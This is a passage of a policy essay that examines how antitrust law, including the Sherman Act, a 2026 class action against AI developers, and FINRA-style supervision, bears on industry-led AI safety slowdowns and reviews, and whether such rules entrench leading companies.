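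Developers of open models may partly avoid this problem if they can remove dangerous knowledge during training, which would leave less for a user to restore. The review body would then have to try retraining the model, as an attacker would, and test the result. Smaller open models would not need this test. The European Union's AI Act already excuses most open general-purpose models from some paperwork, but not models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

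Palihapitiya's larger claim, that power would end up with Anthropic in particular, is weaker because OpenAI and Google also sell closed models and would have the same advantage. The rules would strengthen this small group much more clearly than any one company in it. There is also less evidence for the claim about Anthropic than for the one about fixed costs, since no compulsory review of the kind Hassabis proposes has yet shown how many open models would fail.

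### Why competitors cannot simply agree to wait

Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". Such an agreement might be illegal, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 1 does not stop a company from deciding on its own to delay a product.

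Four consumers filed a class action in California on 18 September 2026, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would get slower improvements for their money (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

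The consumers first have to prove that there was an agreement. They rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Neither post named a speed or date, and companies that separately decide to do the same thing have not broken the law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, may have helped the consumers more by confirming that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though that could have been lawful work on testing.

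Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without a detailed inquiry. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A common test for dangerous capabilities could pass, because it would make products easier for customers to compare. A promise to release nothing before June is much closer to an agreement to restrict output.

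Safety alone may not justify such a promise. An engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price before a client chose an engineer, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and said that only Congress could make an exception to antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers want a delay to make the public safer, not less safe as the carmakers' alleged delay did, but under the engineers' case that difference may not make their agreement legal.

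Amodei recognised the risk and asked for a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption. Many would welcome guidance from the Justice Department or the FTC. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the government should regulate AI directly because major developers had already shown they do not put safety first. The business lobby's sample is not representative. Still, guidance is a reasonable approach to testing and incident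 reports, though a much weaker basis for an agreement to hold back products.

### How supervision protects FINRA

Stockbrokers' rules raise the same problem, because competitors help write them. The courts have solved it partly by asking whether the government actually supervises the rules. In 1963 the Supreme Court refused to protect the New York Stock Exchange after it ordered members to cut their telephone connections to two outside dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's order. In 1975 the Court did protect the exchange's fixed commissions, which would otherwise have been price-fixing, because Congress had let the SEC supervise them and the SEC was actively doing so.

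FINRA benefits from the same principle. The SEC approves its rules and reviews its penalties, so an antitrust suit could force a broker to choose between two federal laws. An AI body would get similar protection if Congress gave an agency power over its rules and the agency used that power. To protect a slowdown, the agency would have to approve its length, the companies it covers and the conditions for ending it. Approving the body's creation and leaving its members to decide the rest would probably not be enough.

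The developers' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no such supervisor. It could still write tests, certify auditors and collect incident reports under the rule of reason. If it told its founders to wait 60 days before each release, they would be competitors carrying out an agreement to delay, even if they called the agreement a standard. The authority itself could also be liable. In 1982 the Supreme Court held an engineering society responsible after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used its letterhead to cast doubt on a competitor's safety device.

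To reduce its antitrust risk, a private body can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers, from suing. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that notifies the government can limit its damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount, but the law does not protect the competing companies that take part. Those companies can still lobby together for a compulsory slowdown, because antitrust law generally does not apply to joint petitions to the government.

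Government supervision protects developers from antitrust suits and gives smaller companies someone to appeal to. It does not fully prevent capture, since the leading companies may influence the agency too. Ferguson's suspicion is strongest when companies ask for both an antitrust exemption and barriers to entry but do not want an agency that can overrule them.

### When weak rules help the leaders

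The leading companies could also gain from rules that are too weak. Berkowitz writes that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. In the three-developer example, a 30-day hold costs the largest developer up to $900 million in lost sales. If a voluntary body persuaded Congress to delay a compulsory hold for a year, and the developer released three models in that time, it could avoid losing up to $2.7 billion in sales.

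If a review body with weak rules took the place of a binding law, the leading companies would gain most, because the law would have applied to their models first. Small developers would not lose, since weak rules would cost them little to follow too. The public would lose if the reviews required by the law would have caught something dangerous.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a discouraging precedent. American manufacturers launched it in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their safety and environmental practices, but in its early years the programme had no outside audits or real penalties. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that they were reducing their pollution more slowly. In a later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran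 and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised plants' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

The White House accord requires outside auditors, which the early Responsible Care programme did not, but neither included penalties. A private body can be stricter, as INPO is, though INPO's members had reasons to obey that AI developers may lack. None of this proves that the developers want to delay a law, since Stan reported that they had first sought federal oversight.

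The companies' positions on specific rules are better evidence of their motives than their general statements about safety. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, has called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models, Berkowitz reports, and Amodei wants a federal agency to have that power from the first day. Such an agency could block Anthropic's own products, so it is hard to explain the proposal as a plan for weak regulation. But the company risks little by supporting a strict law while the president opposes new AI rules. Its support will be stronger evidence if it continues when Congress is about to pass the law.
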